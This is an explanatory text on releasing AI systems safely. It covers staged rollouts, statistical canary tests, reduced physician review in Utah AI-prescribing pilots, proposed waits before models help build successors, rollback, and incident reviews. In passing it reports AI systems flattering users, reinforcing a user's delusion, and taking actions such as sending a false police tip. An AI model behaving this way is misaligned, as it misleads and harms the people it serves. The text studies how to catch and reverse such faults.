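Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested shadow running as part of a staged process for upgrading a simulated robot's skills, over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. When they installed each new version directly, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round. With the staged process, the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that sandbox tests alone could not detect. The researchers chose which kinds of faulty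 upgrade to include, so these percentages are a poor guide to results for chatbots.

The release next goes to customers who have volunteered to try new versions. They can report that an answer was confusing or oddly flattering, and some will use the release on long projects that no test covers, but they tend to be keen and forgiving. If several describe the same problem, the team can run a targeted comparison before the release goes to customers who didn't volunteer.

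A canary is a new version released to a random share of customers, say 1%. The team compares them with an equally large group still on the old version, so that a busy afternoon affects both. Netflix's canary system, Kayenta, also starts new servers for the old version, because servers that have run for weeks can behave differently from new ones. Canaries are good at revealing crashes, delays and failed tool calls, and software can stop the rollout automatically when these increase.

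Sending more traffic to the new version reveals overload and rarer faults. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a fault that affects one in 100,000 requests occurs about once a day at 1% of traffic and 25 times a day at 25%. At full release, the new version carries the whole load, and the team loses its comparison group unless it keeps some traffic on the old version.

Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level *δ* if the chance that it accepts an unacceptable version is at most *δ*. If three steps each let through 20% of bad releases and their errors were independent, only 0.8% of bad releases would pass all three. But the errors are rarely independent. A team that checks the same speeds and ratings at every step can miss the same model that flatters users three times, and Anthropic's canaries may have missed the 2025 serving bugs for a similar reason.

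### How much exposure staging saves

With a staged rollout, the exposure formula has to count the share of traffic at each step:

$$E = N \times s \times \sum_i r_i t_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of traffic that gets the release at step *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the number of days the fault is live at that step. The sum gives exposure in full-traffic days. The table uses a rollout with one day each at 1%, 5% and 25% of traffic, then 100%, assuming the team withdraws a faulty release as soon as it notices the fault.

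| Fault noticed after | Full-traffic days, staged | Full-traffic days, all at once | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 days | 0.06 | 2 | 97% |
| 3 days | 0.31 | 3 | 90% |
| 4 days | 1.31 | 4 | 67% |
| 7 days | 4.31 | 7 | 38% |
| 14 days | 11.31 | 14 | 19% |

If a fault affects 0.8% of 10 million daily requests and the team notices it after two days, staging cuts the number of bad answers from 160,000 to 4,800, a factor of about 33. If the team needs 14 days, staging cuts the total only from 1.12 million to about 905,000. However late the team notices, this schedule can't prevent more bad answers than the fault would cause in 2.69 days of full traffic, because everyone has the release by the fourth day.

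Each stage therefore has to last longer than detection takes, which is why soak periods are useful. If the team holds the release at 5% until day 14, exposure is 0.66 full-traffic days, about 21 times less than with an immediate full release. OpenAI recognized the problem with its flattering GPT‑4o update two days after full release, so holding the update at a small share of traffic for even a few days would have spared most users.

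Soaking also delays good releases. Suppose one release in 50 has a fault that takes 14 days to notice, and the team lengthens the 5% step from one day to 13. The longer step avoids 10.65 full-traffic days of exposure if the release is faulty, but loses 11.4 full-traffic days of improvement if it is sound. Since sound releases are 49 times as common, the longer step is worthwhile only if a faulty release harms the average request at least about 52 times as much as a sound one improves it. A small change to the tone of answers probably doesn't meet that condition, but a change to advice about medicines easily could.

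A team that releases twice a day can't give every release a long soak. With a 14-day soak, 28 releases would be soaking at once, and giving each its own 5% of traffic would take 140% of the traffic. The team has to reserve long soaks for changes that could affect the quality of answers.

The table also assumes that the time to notice a fault doesn't depend on how many people have the release. That is reasonable if the team examines the canary closely, but wrong if it waits for complaints. Suppose staff react only after 400 complaints, and the fault would produce 800 a day at full traffic. An immediate full release would reach 400 in half a day. A staged release would take 3.19 days, and total exposure by then would be the same, equal to half a day at full traffic. Staging would therefore delay detection without reducing exposure.

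A small canary on a small service may get too little traffic to be useful. The boot shop has 200 conversations a day, so a 1% canary would get two. At that rate, collecting the 2,800 graded answers needed to detect a 3-point drop would take nearly four years. A 50% split would take four weeks, but half the customers would be exposed to the new version throughout. The shop would do better to rely mainly on tests before release and use a canary only to catch obvious breakdowns.

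### Checking results while the test is running

A team running a canary checks the results often so that it can stop a bad release as soon as they look bad. But an ordinary significance test assumes a single check at a time chosen in advance. The measured difference between two equally good versions varies by chance. It has a 5% chance of being beyond the threshold at any given moment, but a much higher chance of crossing it at some point.

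In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. If a team makes 700 sound releases a year and checks each ten times, about 135 will show a false difference, and roughly half of those will look like regressions.

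One remedy is to make each check stricter. *Group Sequential Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials* (Pocock, 1977) keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% over five checks by requiring significance at about 1.6% each time. *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (O'Brien and Fleming, 1979) makes the early checks extremely strict and leaves the last one close to 5%. Pocock's method stops a moderately bad release sooner, but without an early stop it needs about 23% more data than a single test with the same 80% power, compared with about 3% more for O'Brien and Fleming's.

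Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) provides a way to check a new version after every answer, using a rule set in advance. Suppose a shop knows that the old version of its AI system gets 20% of answers wrong, and wants to catch a new version that gets 23% wrong. The shop starts with a score of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.23/0.20, or 1.15, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.77/0.80, or 0.9625. The shop stops the release if the score reaches 20.

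If the new version is no worse than the old one, these multipliers average exactly 1 (0.2 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 0.9625). The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's average holdings stay at $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5%, no matter how often the shop checks the score.

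The test also detects worse faults sooner. If the new version's true error rate is 23%, the score takes about 1,100 answers on average to reach 20. At 30%, it takes about 200. Wald's full procedure also has a lower limit, at which the team can stop testing and accept the release.

Teams seldom know the old error rate exactly or how large a drop to expect. Johari, Koomen and colleagues (2017), in *Peeking at A/B Tests*, adapted Wald's approach to commercial experiments whose owners check results whenever they like. Netflix uses related methods to monitor canaries continuously, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian describe in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). Their tests compare the full range of measurements as well as averages, so they can detect a release that makes the slowest-starting videos even slower to start but hardly affects the rest.

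### What early groups cannot reveal

Random selection makes a canary much more representative than a group of volunteers, but the timing can still skew the results. A one-day stage on a Saturday misses the questions that businesses ask during the week. People may also rate a new version highly because it is new.

Because teams usually assign whole users or sessions to a version, one person's unusual project can produce many similar requests, and a large request count can exaggerate how much the team knows. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

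$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of requests per user, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same user. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 100,000 requests provide only about as much information as 15,000 independent ones.

A canary can also miss faults that appear only in older sessions. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a two-hour canary would have contained few affected sessions. Some users keep a conversation open across a release. If the service leaves them on the old version, the canary won't show how the new version handles old conversations. If it moves them to the new version, they may experience faults that users starting new conversations don't. The team should deliberately test both cases.

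Even on a large service, a very rare fault may not occur often enough to be recognized during the early stages of a rollout. If a fault affects one request in a million, a service with 10 million daily requests will see about three cases across one-day steps at 1%, 5% and 25%, and nobody may recognize them as related. Harms that develop slowly are even harder to catch. ChatGPT reinforced Allan Brooks's delusion over 21 days, and a three-day ramp would have covered only the first three.

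### Restricting who gets access

Staged rollout depends on the developer being able to withdraw a release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can take down its own download page, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have made and can run on their own computers, so it has to take any precautions before publication.

OpenAI released GPT‑2 in stages in 2019, publishing weaker versions in February, May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it studied the risks with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. The small difference gave OpenAI a reason to expect that releasing the full model would do little extra harm.

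In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was weaker reassurance than a canary release that showed no problems, because OpenAI had no logs of what people did with their copies. Holding back the largest model had also become less effective by then, because two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own model of the same size in August.

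Restricted releases in 2026 have also been used to let defenders repair security flaws before attackers have models that can exploit them. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations that build or maintain important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws. These organizations can tell a developer a lot about whether a model helps security experts, but very little about what teenagers or fraudsters would do with it. The choice of organizations also determines whose software gets repaired first.

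Developers sometimes stop at one of these stages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed one model's full internal deployment.

### Loosening human checks

A team can also keep a system's role the same and reduce how closely people check it. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which AI writes first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the checks loosen as follows:

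| Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | None reported |

Before loosening the checks, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The agreement target is reasonably demanding, because an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only about a 6% chance of agreeing in 95 or more of 100 cases. It may still be easier to meet than it appears, because physicians who see a proposed prescription might accept it even if they would have chosen another treatment.

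The safety target is weaker. By the rule of three, finding no serious adverse events in 100 patients would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and finding none in 500 patients with a rate of up to 0.6%. Nolla chose acne partly because treating it carries little risk, which makes these limits easier to accept. Acne treatments applied to the skin often take two or three months to work, so the first four weeks may reveal irritation but not whether the AI chose a good treatment.

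The final level of checking is much less likely to catch errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a random sample of 100 has only about a 40% chance of including even one of the five. Patients would have to report most of the others. This lighter checking could cover up to 40 of the pilot's 52 weeks, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month term. The agreement also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs, which gives the company a financial reason to catch errors even when no physician is checking.

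An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says instead that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random.

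If 250 patients each renew one drug, there is barely more than one patient per drug, so an error specific to one drug could easily go unnoticed. Checking 250 renewals per class gives much better coverage. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the American Medical Association and other physician groups urged caution and want clinicians to remain central to prescribing decisions.

### Approving kinds of change in advance

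When software changes often, requiring regulators to approve every update delays improvements, but a product they approve only once may soon be very different from what they examined. In Utah, a change to Nolla's approved proposal needs the written agreement of all parties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an alternative for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan.

Congress authorized predetermined change control plans for medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software two years later. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan generally needs one.

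For example, a company whose software finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The regulator would approve the plan, including the test for release, before the retrained version existed. The test could require that version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a separate set of images, with no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that failed.

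Such a plan works well when the software has a narrow purpose and the right answers are known. It would be much harder to write one for a general chatbot, whose users keep finding new purposes for it. If a product is built on a rented model and the supplier changes that model without notice, the manufacturer also cannot run the promised tests before the change goes live.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

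AI companies use their models to help develop new ones, so an undetected fault in one model could affect its successor. Some proposals would delay this use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable successors.

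The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. He says current models can't yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon.

The delay to the next model would usually be shorter than the wait, because researchers could keep using the old model. Suppose the old model lets them do two days' unaided work in one, and the new model would let them do two and a half. After a 90-day wait, they would be 45 days of unaided work behind. They could do that work in 18 days with the new model, so the next model would arrive 18 days late. If the new model instead let them do ten days' work in one, the delay would be 72 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delay after a large jump in capability, which is when Amodei most wants to slow things down.

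Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which in the first case would delay the next model by less than three days. Amodei says that even a limited wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure on AI companies. The gap also supports the objection that a company that waits voluntarily and alone bears the whole burden while its competitors continue.

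A law would remove that problem among the companies it covers, but not abroad. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and the same concern applies, though less strongly, to a 90-day wait that those states don't observe. He also acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests, when it has called for AI rules. That accusation is less convincing here because the wait would restrict Anthropic's own most capable models.

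A more practical objection is that a delay reveals problems only if people use the time to look for them. Anthropic's recent experience offers some support for using delays this way. The company postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security and monitoring. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count doesn't show how many were serious.

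Ninety days may also be too short. Anthropic took from January to August 2026 to find one incident in transcripts it had already stored. And the rule would be hard to enforce. If an engineer uses the new model to fix a bug in software the whole company shares, the next model's developers benefit from the fix whether or not anyone intended it.

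## Rollback and incident review

A staged rollout limits how far a fault spreads, but someone still has to remove the fault and repair the damage. The response usually has six steps: recognize the fault, rank its severity, contain it, roll back, confirm that the rollback worked, and tell the people affected.

### Responding to a fault

OpenAI's response to its flattering GPT‑4o update included most of these steps. After staff recognized the problem, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025 to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults.

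The prompt edit was containment, which limits harm before the team has found or removed the cause. A team can also switch off one feature, pass certain questions to staff, or take the whole service offline. The right choice depends on how serious the harm is in each case, whether it can be reversed, and how many people the fault could affect. The boot shop might use three levels of severity.

| Severity | Example | Response |
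|---|---|---|
| Critical | The chatbot shows customers other people's orders | Take it offline immediately, day or night |
| Serious | It promises refunds that the shop won't pay | Send refund questions to staff and roll back the same day |
| Minor | Its answers are too long | Fix it in the next release |

The first ranking is partly a guess, because staff rarely know yet how many customers a fault has reached. They should start with the higher of two plausible levels and lower it if the evidence allows.

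Teams often skip the confirmation step. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on site reliability engineering (Google's approach to keeping services running), describes an AI agent that responds to production alerts. After each repair, the agent waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. A wrong refund deadline doesn't set off an alert, so the boot shop would have to rerun the conversations that went wrong. If the fault appears in one try out of ten, a version that still has it will pass 30 tries in a row about 4% of the time.

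The team also has to check every place where the service runs. When Anthropic published its account of the 2025 serving bugs, it was still rolling out the routing fix on Amazon's platform.

Besides telling users that the fault is gone, the boot shop should find the customers who received a wrong deadline, correct the advice, and decide whether to honor refunds the chatbot promised. In April 2026, Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers. This compensated people whose allowance the caching bug had used up, but not those who had built on poor code.

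### Why an AI release is hard to undo

A rollback has to restore a configuration whose parts work together. Suppose the boot shop releases a new prompt and a new order-lookup tool on the same day, and the prompt tells the model to use a delivery date that only the new tool supplies. If staff restore the old tool but keep the new prompt, the chatbot may start inventing dates.

Some data from the faulty version also remains after the rollback. If that version stored exchange requests in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. The shop can avoid this by storing requests in both formats until the soak period ends. Conversations are harder to clean up. When a user returns to an old chat, the flattering replies are still there, and the restored model may continue in the same tone.

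The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more a rollback removes. If a team releases twice a day and finds a fault after 14 days, returning to the version before the fault also withdraws 27 other releases, perhaps including a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and expect it to get worse as AI speeds up coding. They recommend using feature flags to switch off only the faulty code. They also want AI to help engineers "fix forward", which means releasing a targeted repair instead of rolling back.

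Feature flags and repairs written during an incident are both hard to test thoroughly. Ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and a repair is a new release that engineers have little time to test. Rollback is usually safer when few changes have been made since the fault was introduced, while releasing a repair makes more sense when the old version has a known security hole.

An old version may also contain an unknown fault. The workaround that Anthropic removed in August 2025 had been masking a fault in the shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Rolling back the August change restored the workaround, but the fault remained and could have caused errors again if someone removed the workaround later. Anthropic therefore also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

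Restoring an agent's software is often easier than reversing its actions. Rolling back the models would not have withdrawn the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police or the visa applications another model submitted. A team needs a list of what the agent did and, where possible, a way to reverse each kind of action. For example, a shop can cancel a refund before the bank pays it, but it can't unsend an email.

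An operator should also stop any agents that are running before it changes versions, or a task may start on one version and finish on another. Google's system has an emergency control that pauses every agent action in progress. The system also requires agents' tools to offer a "dry run", which predicts an action's effects without carrying it out.

Even a rehearsed rollback can fail. In Qin and colleagues' simulated robot upgrades, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where a skill's behavior drifted after activation. Before activating a new version, their process checks that the existing methods for stopping and recovering the robot still work with it. A chatbot team could do the same by rolling back each major release once on test servers before giving it to customers.

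Users may also object to losing a version they like. When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users within days because many complained. Some described the old model as a friend. This attachment is another reason to roll back quickly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after a few days, but if it had waited six months, many users would probably have fought to keep it.

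### When the supplier changes the model

The boot shop can restore its own prompt and documents at any time, but it can't restore a model that its supplier has replaced. Many suppliers therefore offer pinned versions, which are dated releases that a customer can request by name. With a pinned version, the shop keeps the same weights until it chooses to switch, and it can run its 300 questions on the new version first.

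Pinning a model version doesn't pin the software that runs it. During the 2025 serving bugs, customers who requested the same Claude model could still get worse answers, because the faults were in the serving system rather than the weights. The repair also changed some results. Anthropic warned that the exact calculation used in the repair could slightly alter which tokens the model considered, and that a few customers might need to adjust a sampling setting.

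In the 2026 Claude Code episode, by contrast, companies that called the models directly and supplied their own prompts were unaffected. A customer that uses only the supplier's model has more to build and maintain, but fewer of the supplier's changes can reach its users.

A customer who stays on a pinned version also misses improvements, including better resistance to attacks, and suppliers eventually retire old models. After 18 months on one version, the customer may have to accept several updates at once, by a deadline, and will find it hard to tell which one caused a problem. It is better to test each new version when it appears, even if the customer doesn't adopt it.

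The shop should also run a few of its questions every night on the pinned model. If the scores fall when neither the model's name nor anything at the shop has changed, the problem is probably with the supplier. Staff can then send the supplier the failing questions and switch to a second model if they have already tested one.

### What an incident review contains

An incident review begins once the service is working again. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on site reliability engineering, recommends deciding in advance which events require one. Its examples include data loss, a rollback, a slow repair, and any problem that monitoring missed and people discovered. Both Anthropic episodes would have required a review under the last criterion, even if few users had noticed.

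If the boot shop's chatbot had quoted last year's returns page for nine days, the review might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | 3 March, 02:00: overnight job re-indexes the files. 12 March, 11:00: returns desk reports wrong deadlines. 12 March, 15:00: staff remove the old page and rerun the failed questions. |
| Impact | 140 wrong answers, including 31 promised refunds |
| Contributing causes | The old page was still in the folder; the search ignored dates; the test questions ran only when the model changed |
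| Detection | A member of staff noticed after nine days; no alert existed |
| Actions | Run the test questions after every re-index (search engineer, by 16 March). Remove expired pages automatically (web editor, by 20 March). Contact the 31 customers (head of returns, by 14 March). |

The review lists three contributing causes because removing any one of them might have prevented the harm. If it listed only the old page left in the folder, staff would delete that page and leave the other two weaknesses in place. The timeline separates the nine days before detection from the four hours of repair to show that the shop has most to gain from detecting problems sooner.

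The second *Postmortem Culture* chapter, in Google's later workbook, compares a bad review of a real outage with a good one. In the bad version, the team took four months to publish, gave every action the same priority, and proposed to "make humans less error-prone". Only one action was in the company's work-tracking system. The team published the good version within a week of the incident closing, and gave each action an owner, a priority and a checkable outcome, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines goes offline.

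Google wants incident reviews to avoid blaming individuals, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and the company then learns of faults later or not at all. Reviewers should assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and ask why that information was wrong or missing. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service. He rolled it back at once, so the outage lasted only four minutes, and colleagues gave him two bonuses. An engineer who feared for his job might have looked for another explanation before rolling back.

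Avoiding blame can also protect people with authority from fair criticism. OpenAI's review of the GPT‑4o update, for example, leaves out who decided to launch and what that person stood to gain. A review can record that the head of a product overruled a warning, and under what rule, without calling anyone careless. A blameless review also doesn't settle what a company owes to people it has harmed, which is a separate matter for the company, its regulators and sometimes the courts.

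### Error budgets

An error budget sets the total number of failures a service may have in a given period, whereas a review deals with one failure at a time. If the service exceeds its budget, the team slows releases.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model policy from Google for an online game. The service aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. This allowance is its error budget. While the service stays within budget, the team releases as usual. If it exceeds the budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the total for the previous four weeks is back within budget. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a review. The policy restricts releases because changes caused about 70% of the outages.

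For an AI service, the target might be that 99.5% of a million monthly answers are acceptable, which allows 5,000 failures. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers for the whole month causes 8,000 failures, so feature releases pause. If the team finds and removes the same fault after five days, the fault causes about 1,300 failures, enough to require a review under Thurgood's rule but not a pause. This gives the team a reason to invest in monitoring, because detecting faults early lets it keep releasing features.

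Google Cloud (2018) recommends counting failures over a rolling period. If a team counted by calendar month and had 8,000 failures by 31 March, the count would reset and it could resume releases the next morning. Over a rolling 30-day period, the old failures would drop out of the total at about 267 a day, so the team would wait 12 days after the repair, if nothing else went wrong.

Google Cloud warns that if developers keep building features during a release pause, the changes accumulate and broken releases become almost inevitable afterward. The team should therefore release the waiting changes one at a time.

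The rules also need exceptions that suit AI. Thurgood's policy treats data changes as releases, but a boot shop that froze its documents couldn't correct a wrong returns page. Teams also often can't explain a drop in quality. In a worked example from Google Cloud, engineers investigate an unexplained outage for a week. If they still don't know the cause, they pause feature releases until the outage is more than 30 days old. An AI team could apply the same rule to a decline it can't reproduce.

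### Deciding that an answer failed

A game server can usually detect a failed request automatically, but a person or a model has to judge a chatbot's answers, and small errors in judging can outnumber the failures the budget allows. A model judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound answers will raise nearly 10,000 false alarms in a million answers, about twice the 5,000 real failures allowed. If people instead grade a random 1,000 answers, they should expect five failures at the limit and eight with the 0.8% fault. With that fault present, they still have about a 19% chance of finding five or fewer and missing the breach. The team needs larger samples, or a judge whose results people have checked and corrected.

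The harder problem is defining failure. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model, so an error budget based on ratings would have counted many of its worst answers as successes. A feature's developers also have an interest in defining failure narrowly, because they lose their freedom to release when the failure count rises. In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. In the boot shop, the returns desk staff would be a good choice to settle them, since they know the rules and deal with the customers who received bad advice.

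Whoever decides should write down the criteria beforehand but be able to revise them later. If the shop learns in June that a certain kind of reassuring answer misleads people, it should regrade the previous month's answers. Thurgood's policy similarly requires reliability work if a service appeared to meet its target only because errors were misclassified.

Under a single budget, a clumsy sentence also counts as much as a leaked address. The shop could set separate limits for wrong deadlines and poor style. It should have no budget for leaked orders, and one case should be enough to stop releases and start a review.

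### Whether reviews prevent repeats

Google's best evidence that incident reviews work is a single case. Its engineers reran a failed job to retire one rack of servers. The list of machines to erase was now empty, and the software treated an empty list as every machine. Within minutes, it had wiped the disks of all Google's servers of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because other data centers took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took two days. Engineers then spent several weeks adding safeguards. Google says this work dramatically reduced how far and how fast a similar incident spread three years later.

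This is a plausible account of a review limiting later damage, but it gives no figures for the second incident. Companies are also more likely to publish a success than a review that changed nothing. Google also says it has fewer outages because of its reviews, but it doesn't compare itself with anyone.

Better evidence comes from A/B tests at Google of an AI tool that suggests causes during an incident, partly by finding similar past incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that its suggestions cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. The tests covered the whole tool, so they don't show how much the records of old incidents contributed, or whether reviews prevent new ones.

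Most companies have too few serious incidents to measure directly whether reviews prevent them. Suppose a company has three a year and good reviews would halve that number. To detect the improvement with 80% power, it would need about 16 years of records from before the change and 16 from after. It can more easily check whether staff finish the follow-up actions on time, or reintroduce an old fault on test servers and see whether the new safeguards catch it.

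The public reviews from OpenAI and Anthropic allow another kind of check, because each promised specific remedies.

| Remedy | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evaluations | Sycophancy tests and broader tests of behavior | More sensitive tests, run continuously in production | A broad set of tests for every system prompt change |
| Human testing | More weight for expert testers | — | More staff using the public version |
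| More cautious release | Optional "alpha" phase; behavior can block a launch | — | Soak periods and gradual rollout for some changes |
| Checks on code and prompts | — | Tests for unexpected characters | Wider code review; prompt changes easier to audit |
| Handling user reports | — | Tools to investigate reports while protecting privacy | — |
| Telling users about changes | Announce small updates and their known limits | — | Explain product decisions on X and GitHub |

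Better evaluations are the only promise that appears in all three. That is partly because, in hindsight, some test could always have caught the missed fault. The promise is easy to make after any incident, but the next fault may still be one that no test covers.

This is roughly what happened at Anthropic. The serving bugs did not recur in the 2026 episode, and the company could quickly rule out its serving systems. The tests it promised in 2025 may have helped, although Anthropic doesn't say so. But the new faults were in the product around the model, where the promised production tests would not necessarily have found them.

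The weakness in detection recurred. In both episodes, Anthropic at first mistook complaints for normal variation in feedback, so the better tools it promised in 2025 for investigating such reports either came too late or were not enough. Google's Detectr system uses AI to group support tickets, forum messages and social media posts into possible outages. Google says Detectr has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Such a system might have linked complaints about forgetfulness sooner, but engineers would still have had to find the cause.

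Companies could also have learned more from each other. Anthropic's new rule requires a broad set of tests on every system prompt change. It applies a lesson that OpenAI had published eleven months earlier, that no launch should be treated as small.

OpenAI's own record is mixed, since it added the promised sycophancy tests but later released models that did worse than their predecessors on self-harm.

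None of the three reviews names an owner or a deadline for its promises. The companies may well have set them internally, but outsiders can't check. Some of the promises are also too vague to test. A rise from 50% to 51% would satisfy Anthropic's plan for "a larger share" of staff to use the public version. Its promise to test every system prompt change is much better, because an auditor could compare the list of changes with the list of test runs.

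The remedies may also conflict with faster development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect soak periods to become a bottleneck as AI writes more code, and want automated checks that assess releases at machine speed. Such checks should catch crashes and slow responses, but not faults that take time to appear, such as Claude Code's caching bug.

### Incident databases

Most companies publish no incident reviews, so outsiders depend on collections of incidents. Rao and colleagues name three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database, which they credit to the Partnership on AI, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria, as Agarwal and Nene note in a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, so their counts can't be added together or compared. The term "AI incident" also has no agreed definition.

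These databases rely heavily on the news, as participants in NIST's workshops complained. Journalists cover failures that are public, shocking or connected with a famous company, such as Grok's posts about Hitler, which were all three. They have little reason to report on a chatbot that wrongly refuses two exchanges a day, so the databases are likely to miss failures of that kind.

The selection also distorts trends. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur each year and the press reports 2% of them. If growing interest in AI raises that share to 4%, a database will show a rise from 20 incidents to 40, even though the actual number hasn't changed. Databases are therefore a poor guide to how often failures occur, but they are useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible, and a boot shop could turn some of their entries into test questions.

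Companies could supply the missing cases, but they have little reason to volunteer bad news, and it is unclear where they should send it. One workshop participant did not know whether to report a model's behavior in the same place as an ordinary security flaw. Longpre and colleagues, also cited in the review, note that no central body receives reports.

In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use those reports to punish the people who send them. A similar system for AI could protect engineers in the same way, though it would need to remove users' private conversations from the reports.

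### Legal duties to monitor and report

Some laws now require companies to report certain failures. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities.

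| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
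| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

In July 2026, the European Union postponed most requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats them as already binding for AI in some regulated products.

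Providers can argue against that reading because the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a cautious provider would act as if the duties applied.

The exemption for older systems can also slow releases. A single significant design change after the deadline brings a system fully under the Act, so a provider may delay a useful improvement or describe it as minor.

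The guidance is also late. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments in September 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

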